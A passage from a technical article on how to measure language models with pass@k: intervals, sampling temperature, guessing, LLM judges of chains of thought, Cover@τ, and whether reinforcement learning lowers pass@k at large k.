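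A difference between models can be clear at k = 1 and uncertain at a larger k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised average accuracy in each of five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. At k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% intervals for the overall difference in pass@k included zero, so it is unclear which version was better at those values of k. The two versions may still differ there.

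### One temperature for two models

A narrow interval is of little use if the settings favoured one model. A small Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 100, so a comparison at 0.2 would understate its pass@100. A rival that does best at 0.2 would have an advantage, which it might lose if both models used 0.8.

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that the best temperature for a whole test can change with k only because the problems respond differently to temperature. On any single problem, the best temperature is the one with the highest p, whatever k is. Saying that more attempts reward variety is therefore an incomplete explanation of the shift.

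In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy and half are hard. At temperature t, one attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.60 − 0.30t on an easy problem and p = 0.25 + 0.15t on a hard one. Raising the temperature lowers p on the easy problems more than it raises p on the hard ones, so the best temperature for one attempt is 0. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy problems at either setting, and the best temperature is 0.67. Moving from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to 37.5% but raises pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%. Jeong also gives an example in which the best temperature falls as k grows, so using a higher temperature for a larger k is only a reasonable first guess.

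The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports pass@256 for a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. A rival with a score of 60% would beat it at two of these temperatures and lose at the third. (With only 120 problems, some of the variation may be chance.)

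Orly and colleagues compared single temperatures with the best possible mixture of temperatures. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the mixture for at least some values of k, but choosing a separate temperature for each k recovered much of the loss. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the temperature for each model and each k, using problems outside the test. Picking the highest of several test scores would favor lucky results, especially for a model tried at more settings. Chen and colleagues took the best of three temperatures for one rival model, GPT-Neo, and the best of two for another, GPT-J.

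Lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy is a bad idea. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every p becomes 0 or 1. The noise from repeated attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts cannot reduce it.

### Prompts, length limits and tokens

Singh and Singh point out that p is a property of the whole procedure, so changing the prompt, the length limit or how a program extracts the answer changes what pass@k measures. These changes can affect pass@1 and pass@k very differently.

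Suppose the grading program accepts a final answer only if it is inside a box, and a model randomly omits the box in half of its attempts. Its pass@1 halves, but with 20 attempts the loss is small on problems it usually solves, because at least one correct answer will almost certainly have a box. A good model could therefore look bad at k = 1 and fine at k = 100, which an evaluator might mistake for a real crossover. If the prompt never mentions the box and the model never uses one, its score is zero at every k.

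A length limit can lower pass@k at large k much more than it lowers pass@1. Suppose easy problems take 2,000 tokens of reasoning and hard ones take 10,000. A limit of 8,192 tokens doesn't affect the easy problems but cuts off every attempt at the hard ones. Pass@1 may barely change, since the model rarely solved the hard problems anyway. But at large k, the limit removes most of the gain from extra attempts, because that gain would have come from the hard problems. A model that reasons more briefly would look better at large k simply because its attempts fit within the limit.

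Models also use different numbers of tokens per attempt. If one model uses 2,000 tokens and another uses 10,000, at the same price per token, the first can make five attempts for the price of one attempt by the second. A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same budget rather than the same k.

How long a model reasons can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models and settings by average accuracy on problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came 17th at low reasoning effort and third at medium, so a table that listed only the model's name would leave its rank unclear.

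### The case against pass@k

Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models. They say that its estimates vary too much when k is close to the number of attempts sampled, which makes the rankings unstable, and that there is no convenient formula for its uncertainty.

Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each problem. After c correct answers in n attempts, Bayes' rule turns this uniform prior into a Beta distribution with mean (c + 1)/(n + 2). The score is the average of these means over the problems, and the spread of the distributions gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability. Two models share a rank if they are too close to separate at the chosen level of confidence. The method can also handle graded answers, such as partly correct ones, and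 can base the prior on results from an older version of a model.

To test the Bayesian ranking method, Hariri and colleagues simulated 11 models with known success probabilities on 30 questions and average accuracies from 23% to 73%. They then measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one as the number of attempts per question rose from 1 to 80. The Bayesian ranking approached the true one faster than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. Small differences were still hard to detect. With 80 attempts per question, two models with accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% were ranked in the right order only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts.

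Results with 11 real models were similar. On the HMMT problems, the Bayesian ranking settled into its final order after an average of 44 attempts per problem, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On problems from another contest, BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49.

But the final order in these experiments was the ranking by average accuracy. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian score equals (n × average accuracy + 1)/(n + 2), so it always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, as Hariri and colleagues prove. The experiments therefore show that average accuracy is quicker than pass@k at finding which model has the higher average accuracy, but not that it is better at finding which model will solve more problems in k attempts.

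For that question, the Bayesian ranking can be stable but wrong. It would place Model A, with an average accuracy of 50%, above Model B, with 10%, and more attempts would only increase the statistical confidence in that order. Yet a user with a perfect verifier and seven attempts per problem would do better with B. The simulation could not reveal this weakness because all the methods eventually ranked its 11 models the same way.

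An evaluator can also compute a Bayesian pass@k from the same Beta distributions, but the prior then matters much more. With a uniform prior, a problem with no correct answer in 80 attempts has an estimated p of 1/82, or 1.2%, but an estimated pass@80 of 50%, which comes almost entirely from the prior. A sensible prior for large k would have to put far more weight on values of p near zero.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker now that Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives the exact variance. The credible intervals treat the questions as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. For a model with p near 0.5 on all of 30 questions, 80 attempts at each give a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If p instead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of questions alone contributes a standard deviation of about 5.5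 points.

Hariri and colleagues are right that a pass@8 from eight attempts at 30 problems is too noisy to rank similar models, and that rankings need intervals. They also cite evidence that the ordinary 1.96 rule is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred problems, which also affects the paired interval above. Their method is good for a user who will make only one attempt. If she will make many and can check them, she needs more attempts in the evaluation and has to accept a wider interval, because even a precise average accuracy doesn't measure the chance that at least one of her attempts is correct.

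### What a report must state

Other people can check a pass@k score only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the calculation and, ideally, the experiment:

- the exact version of the model and of the test, with any problems left out
- the number of attempts n at each problem, every k reported, and the estimator
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and how the evaluators chose them
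- the full prompt, the tools available, and the limits on length and time
- the program that extracts and grades the answers, with its known errors
- the average number of tokens per attempt, or the cost
- an interval for each score or difference, and whether it allows for the choice of problems
- for any k above n, the assumptions behind the forecast, kept apart from the direct estimates

The most useful addition is a file listing the number of correct answers to each problem. Anyone can use those counts to compute pass@k for every k up to n, find the k where the model's curve crosses another model's, and calculate a paired interval for the difference between them. Brown and colleagues published the grade of every attempt, which let Singh and Singh test forecasts for a thousand attempts without running a model.

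## Does one success in many attempts show ability?

One success shows ability only if the model is unlikely to have got it by luck. On a test with short answers, a lucky guess becomes more likely with every attempt, and pass@k counts it the same as a sound solution.

### How far guessing gets

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random, without reading the problem, is right with probability 0.001. If it makes 1,024 picks, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%.

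| Equally likely answers | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 94% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 29% | 97% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 64% |

A model can also guess after doing part of the work. If it correctly works out that an AIME answer is a multiple of 20, only 50 candidates remain, and 64 random picks among them include the right one 73% of the time.

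How easy a test is to guess therefore depends on k. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates tests from 0 to 3 for guessability, with a rating of at least 2 if uninformed guessing passes 10% of the time or more. AIME is far below that threshold with one guess per problem but above it with 106.

With enough attempts, any model, even an untrained one, can reach a pass@k near 100% by guessing. Softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every text that fits within the length limit, including a correct answer, has some chance of appearing. Some sampling settings remove unlikely tokens altogether, however, so the chance of a particular text can be exactly zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept the point about guessing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, but note that the k required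 is astronomically large. If software drew tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular 200-token proof would appear on average once in 10^1000 attempts.

Guessing a working program is usually hard because it has to pass several tests at once, but how hard depends on how strict the tests are. If a task has ten tests and the correct output for each is a number from 0 to 999, ten random outputs are all right with probability 10^−30. With ten yes-or-no tests, the probability is about 1 in 1,000, the same as for guessing an AIME answer. Weak tests also let through programs that are nearly right.

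A lucky guess at a formal proof still justifies the result, unlike a lucky guess at a numerical answer. A model might try a common one-line proof without any idea why it should work, but if Lean accepts it, the theorem is proved.

### A list of common answers

Real answers are easier to guess than the AIME calculation suggests, because some are much more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gain from repeated sampling they could match by guessing from a fixed list. For every MATH word problem, they guessed the k most frequent answers in the training set, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5. They compared these guesses with the model samples that Brown and colleagues had published for 128 test problems.

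A thousand guesses from the list covered 73% of the problems. All eight Pythia models did worse than the list. Pythia-160M reached only 57%, even with 10,000 attempts.

To show what sampling adds, Yona and colleagues rescale coverage as

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

A model that only matches the list gets 0, and one that solves every problem gets 1. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems, which gives about 0.89, so it solved roughly nine in ten of the problems that the list missed. But those problems made up only 27% of the test, and the list alone covered three quarters as many problems as the model did. Yona and colleagues also tested a mixture that took ten answers from the model and the rest from the list.

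| Source of the k answers | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83% | 94% |
| Ten from that model, the rest from the list | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% |
| Ten from that model, the rest from the list | 90% | 91% |

For the smaller model, 90 guesses added as much coverage as 90 more attempts. At k = 1,000, real attempts were ahead by 6 or 7 points (8 or 9 problems). Yona and colleagues conclude that a model either "knows" an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing.

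The second dataset, EntityQuestions, consists of factual questions, such as which position a footballer plays. Here the list held the most common training answers to the same kind of question, and it beat all four models tested when k was large enough. Questions about playing positions have only 52 different answers in the training data, so 52 guesses cover all of them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the list never repeats an answer, while a model's thousand attempts usually contain far fewer than a thousand different answers. On AIME, listing every number from 0 to 999 solves every problem, but 1,000 random picks solve only 63% of them. So a model that does worse than the list might still do better than random guessing. The comparison also doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Llama may have used sound reasoning to solve the same problems that the list solved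 by luck, and only its written solutions can help settle whether it did.

### Reading the solutions

Yona and colleagues read ten solutions by Pythia-12B that reached the right answer and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, the model had to find how far a cyclist rode. It wrote 10 = 4x without any basis, incorrectly concluded that x = 5, and gave the correct answer of 5 miles. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, had found sound reasoning in nearly all the Llama solutions they read on GSM8K.

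The difference is what one would expect from a strong model on easy problems and a weak model on hard ones. Suppose an attempt finds a sound solution with probability s, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g. The share of right answers that come from sound solutions is then

s / (s + (1 − s)g).

With g = 0.001, as in AIME, this share is 99% when s is 0.1, 50% when s is 0.001, and 9% when s is 0.0001. The formula is the same as the one for the false-positive ceiling, with an answer key as the verifier. Problems that a model solves only at large k have a small s, so they are the ones to check.

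Yue and colleagues did this when they compared base models with versions trained by RLVR and found that the base models scored higher at large k. For problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they read every solution with the right final answer. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one valid chain of thought.

| Test | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
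| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The AIME counts leave out one problem for the base model because the solution skipped steps and was hard to judge. In a similar check of eight mathematics problems with pictures, each model produced a valid chain of reasoning for seven.

These checks are good evidence that the base model's rare successes on GSM8K were mostly not luck. The AIME evidence is much weaker, because with five valid out of six, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. Yue and colleagues had also removed the problems that looked easiest to guess. They asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and dropped every problem it occasionally got right, which cut the test from 30 problems to 18. This was a sensible way to look for real reasoning, but it means the counts don't show how much guessing contributes to a score on the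 full test.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people review solutions step by step on three mathematics tests. Flawed solutions with right answers were more common on harder tests. They were also much more common among the successes counted by pass@k than among solutions picked by a reward model. Removing them narrowed the gap between pass@k and the reward model's picks, so some of the correct answers that selection seemed to miss came from flawed solutions.

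The reviewers counted missing steps as flaws too. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered one AIME problem without showing any intermediate calculation. It may have guessed, or it may have worked out the answer without writing everything down. Wang and colleagues also did not test the newer reasoning models that write long chains of thought.

### Judging the reasoning automatically

People can't read thousands of solutions for every evaluation, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check them. Its score, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and the chain of thought passes the model's check.

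CoT-Pass@k uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts only correct answers that the judge also approves. If two of eight attempts have the right answer, pass@4 is 0.786. If the judge rejects one of the two, CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5.

The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which read each solution three times. Wen and colleagues calculated separate scores for solutions the judge approved at least once, in most readings, and every time. Requiring three approvals helps less if the judge misses the same mistake on every reading.

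Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. They concluded that RLVR had extended what the model could solve by correct reasoning, and that guessing had hidden this gain.

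For example, the judge caught errors in the base model's solution to an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point somewhere else, but still got the right answer, 480.

The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition, where the base model could solve most problems properly with enough attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, training brought no improvement. There was also no clear gap on AIME at large K between another RLVR model and the model it was trained from, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

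### An audit of the judge

CoT-Pass@K is useful only if the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways. The problems came from five mathematics tests in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Each solution had an unedited version and four edited ones:

- The first edit changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and kept the right final answer.
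- The second deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and kept the right final answer.
- The third changed only the final answer.
- The fourth replaced the right answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared.

Three judges read every version three times, using Wen and colleagues' instructions. The table gives the share that each judge approved by majority.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
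|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but rejected fewer when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges respond mainly to whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Wen and colleagues' judge approved most of the wrong answers.

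In CoT-Pass@K, the judge only receives solutions with the right final answer, so it has to catch flawed reasoning rather than wrong answers. The first two edits test whether it can catch flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer.

The edits were fairly mild, though. A reader might forgive one wrong number as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each changed number affected later steps. Treating a rhombus as a square is a much bigger mistake. The judges also reject some real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95% for newer ones.

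Qwen3.6 also rejected rare successes most often. It approved 23% of the correctolutions when a Qwen2.5 model had solved the problem only once or twice in 64 attempts, and 74% when the model had solved it more than 32 times. Guessing would produce this pattern, but rarely solved problems are also harder, and a judge may be more doubtful about any solution to a hard problem.

The audit therefore weakens the case that RLVR extended the model's reasoning on AIME, but does not refute it. Wen and colleagues checked many of the judge's rejections by hand and agreed with them. The approvals are weaker evidence, because if training made the model's solutions look more orderly, the judge might approve more of them even if the reasoning was no better.

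For newer models, the judge makes little difference to the score. Averaged over four tests, CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points below pass@64 for the Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points below for newer Qwen and Gemma models. The newer models usually solve a problem dozens of times in 64 attempts, and the judge has to approve only one of those solutions. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the token limit for one model on the English AIME problems, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, and CoT-Pass@64 was the same as pass@64 at both limits.

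They recommend that anyone proposing such a score publish how the judge responds to deliberate errors and also report ordinary pass@k at more than one token limit. Both seem well worth doing, since judging nearly doubled the number of tokens the evaluation used. The evidence so far covers only mathematics, the models in the newer group had at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the judges was a leading laboratory's strongest model.

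Even a perfect judge of the written reasoning could not establish that the model used it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short and measuring whether the model's answers change. On some tasks the answers hardly changed, and RLVR did not generally increase the reasoning's effect on them. The models could solve many of these tasks without a chain of thought, so a flawed chain on such a task does not necessarily mean that the answer was a guess.

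### Requiring a minimum success rate

Another approach is to measure how often the model succeeds, without checking its reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems whose success probability p is at least τ. For example, Cover@0.2 is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fifth of its attempts.

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k at p = τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from 0 to p gives the chance of solving a problem in k attempts. A problem counts towards Cover@τ for every τ up to its own p. Averaging over the problems therefore gives

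pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ,

with τ running from 0 to 1. The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) are the density of the Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = k. When k is 1, every τ has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0. The share of the weight below any threshold t is 1 − (1 − t)^k.

Suppose Model D has p = 0.01 on every problem, while Model E has p = 0.8 on 60% of the problems and 0 on the rest.

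| | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | Cover@0.01 | Cover@0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1% | 63% | practically 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Model E | 48% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model D's Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.01 and zero above that. At k = 1, only 1% of the weight is below 0.01, so D scores 1%. At k = 100, 63% of the weight is below 0.01, and D overtakes E even though D's success rate on every problem is only 1%. At k = 1,000, nearly all the weight is below 0.01, so E's much greater reliability adds almost nothing to its score.

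Dragoi and colleagues found a real case in a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once. Picking at random among the 30 values would also solve practically all the problems in that many attempts, so the perfect pass@k is no evidence that the model understands probability. The model's Cover@τ was already much lower at τ = 0.2.

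They then trained the same starting model with several reinforcement learning methods. The table shows the scores for three of these methods on integration problems not used in training.

| Training | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO is a simpler version of it that is common in RLVR, and KL-Cov is designed to keep a model's answers varied during training. GRPO leads on average accuracy and at the low threshold, but KL-Cov and PPO solve more problems reliably. The differences in pass@1 are small enough to be due to chance, but those at τ = 0.8 are larger. On a second collection of problems, KL-Cov ranked first on every score, and another method, GSPO, ranked fifth of six at τ = 0.2 and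 second at τ = 0.8.

Cover@τ is easier to interpret than a single pass@k, but it does not detect guessing directly. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses has p = 0.5, so Cover@0.2 would count every problem as solved. The threshold has to be well above the success rate of guessing. A high threshold also excludes real but rare successes. If Models D and E were writing formal proofs, a user who checked 1,000 attempts per theorem with Lean would prove nearly all the theorems with D and only 60% with E, yet D's Cover@0.2 would be zero.

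### What a rare success establishes

If a model finds a formal proof once in a thousand attempts, the theorem is true as stated and the model can produce a proof of it. How soon it could do so again is much less certain. The 95% interval for its chance of success per attempt runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the next proof might take anywhere from about 180 to 40,000 attempts on average. The model may also have remembered the proof from its training data instead of working it out, and Lean would accept the proof either way. To test reasoning, an evaluator needs problems that are newer than the model.

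A rare success in programming is nearly as convincing if the tests are varied and strict. If the tests are weak, one of many faulty programs may just have happened to pass them.

One right answer in 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem is no evidence of ability, because random guessing would produce one on average. Random guessing would produce five or more on only 0.4% of problems. But a model that had narrowed the answer to 50 candidates would get about 20 right without finishing a solution, so the count alone can't rule out informed guessing. An evaluator who uses a large k on such a test should report what guessing would score at the same k and have people read the model's solutions to the problems it rarely gets right.

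On multiple-choice questions, success at large k is not evidence of ability, and the best remedy is to change the questions. Taşaltı and colleagues removed the options from 166 questions from Portuguese school exams and asked for the answer itself.

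## Does training for average accuracy lower pass@k?

Training for average accuracy often lowers pass@k, but not always. In several experiments since 2021, training raised a model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@k at large k, first with fine-tuning on examples and later with RLVR. With RLVR, the drop is usually a few percentage points, and it can grow as training continues. In the clearest exception, from November 2026, reinforcement learning raised a model's pass@k well above its starting level at every k up to 256.

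### Fine-tuning for longer

Cobbe and colleagues noticed the effect in 2021, while preparing a model to write candidate solutions for their GSM8K verifier. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, or passes through the training problems. During training, they measured the share of test problems it solved with one attempt at temperature 0 and with 100 attempts at temperature 0.7, the temperatures they had found to work best. The single-attempt score rose almost steadily, but the 100-attempt score peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They therefore trained the model that wrote the candidates for only two epochs, although longer training would have improved its single-attempt score.

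In February 2025, Chen, Raventós and colleagues reported the same effect on MATH. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems to give the final answer without any reasoning, then tested it on another 500.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k, k about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
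| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Between the first epoch and the fourth, average accuracy rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by almost 21 points, or about 100 of the 500 problems. The model trained for one epoch was already ahead at k = 16. The result also held for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses. A model that writes only a final answer can easily be right by luck, as Yona and colleagues' list of common answers was. If longer training makes the model repeat its most frequent answers, the model also makes fewer different guesses. The table doesn't show how much of the fall comes from fewer lucky guesses and how much from lost ability.

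### RLVR against the base model

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR has the same effect. They mostly used models that other groups had already trained, and compared each one with the model it started from.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
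| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR, which used the GRPO algorithm and problems from GSM8K and MATH. The starting models for programming and image tasks had already had some fine-tuning, so they were not strictly base models.

Both models in each comparison used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Answers could run to 16,384 tokens, or about twice that for the 14-billion-parameter programming model. Models typically got 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The prompts contained no worked examples, and without them base models often produce badly formatted answers. This hurts the base models most at k = 1, so part of RLVR's lead at small k may come from better formatting.

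The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two of the trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were known for strong results on AIME 2024, yet they fell behind there too after starting nearly 30% ahead. The curves for programming and for problems with pictures had much the same shape. The programming results are stronger evidence because lucky guesses are rarer there.

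The lists of solved problems show little sign of new ability after training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Neither list would prove much alone. If training had made no difference and four AIME problems had changed hands by chance, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight. The case rests on the same pattern appearing in so many models and tests. (Wen and colleagues dispute the AIME results in particular, because some of the base model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning.)

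### Six algorithms and one longer run

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms. They used 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept another 821 for testing. These results are less discouraging than the curves for the released models.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
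| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Except in the longer GRPO runs, training more than doubled average accuracy and changed pass@256 by no more than about 2 points. On MATH-500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. Training therefore did little to raise pass@k at large k in these runs, but it hardly lowered it either.

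After 450 steps, however, GRPO's pass@256 was 5.2 points below the base model's, a difference of about 43 problems. The later steps also did little for average accuracy on the test problems, which rose only from 25.1% to 28.3% between steps 150 and 450, while accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Stopping at step 150 would have been better for large k.

Giving the trained model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 slightly improved its pass@k at large k, and so did raising its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The base model still scored higher at large k in both cases, so using the same temperature for both models doesn't explain the result.

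### Are the trained model's solutions new?

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained model's solutions were already within the base model's range. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token)),

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

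Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from its RLVR version, and computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The RLVR answers had perplexity about as low as the base model's most typical answers. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had but adds no new reasoning, so the base model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can reason through.

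Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity is also poor at detecting a single new idea. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take only once in 1,000 attempts, and every other token is ordinary. That step raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%. The counts of solved problems are therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the perplexities.

### Learning from a stronger model

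Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on long chains of thought by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that its pass@k was well above the base model's along the whole curve. They attribute this difference from RLVR to the teacher, which can supply reasoning that the student would never have written, whereas RLVR can only reward what the model writes itself.

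Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions kept or raised coverage at k = 256 on all six mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning with DAPO lowered coverage on four tests and raised it on the two AIME tests. On Minerva, the pass@k curves for the two methods cross.

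| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 40.8% | 55.2% |

This result differs from the two older experiments, in which fine-tuning lowered pass@k. In those experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained on the same few thousand problems up to 100 times, and the Llama model learned bare answers. The number of passes over the training data and the content of the solutions probably matter more than whether the method counts as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

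### Prolonged reinforcement learning

The best-known objection to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), from 2025. ProRL argues that base models keep up with models trained by reinforcement learning only in fields the base models already know well, such as mathematics, and that long training on more varied tasks can teach a model to solve new problems. The training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and used several measures to keep its answers varied over a long run.

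Wu and colleagues, who include several of the ProRL researchers, tested this claim with far more attempts per question. They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics, up to 16,384 on logic puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks. They did the same for larger models from other developers. For each question, they recorded whether the model solved it at least once before training and whether it did so after.

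| Trained model | Questions | Newly solved | No longer solved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 3,404 | 48 | 175 | −3.7 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 | −1.8 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 | −0.8 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 | −0.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 | −0.2 points |

If training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many newly solved questions as lost ones. A split of 48 to 175 is far too lopsided to be luck, but a split of 16 to 23 could be.

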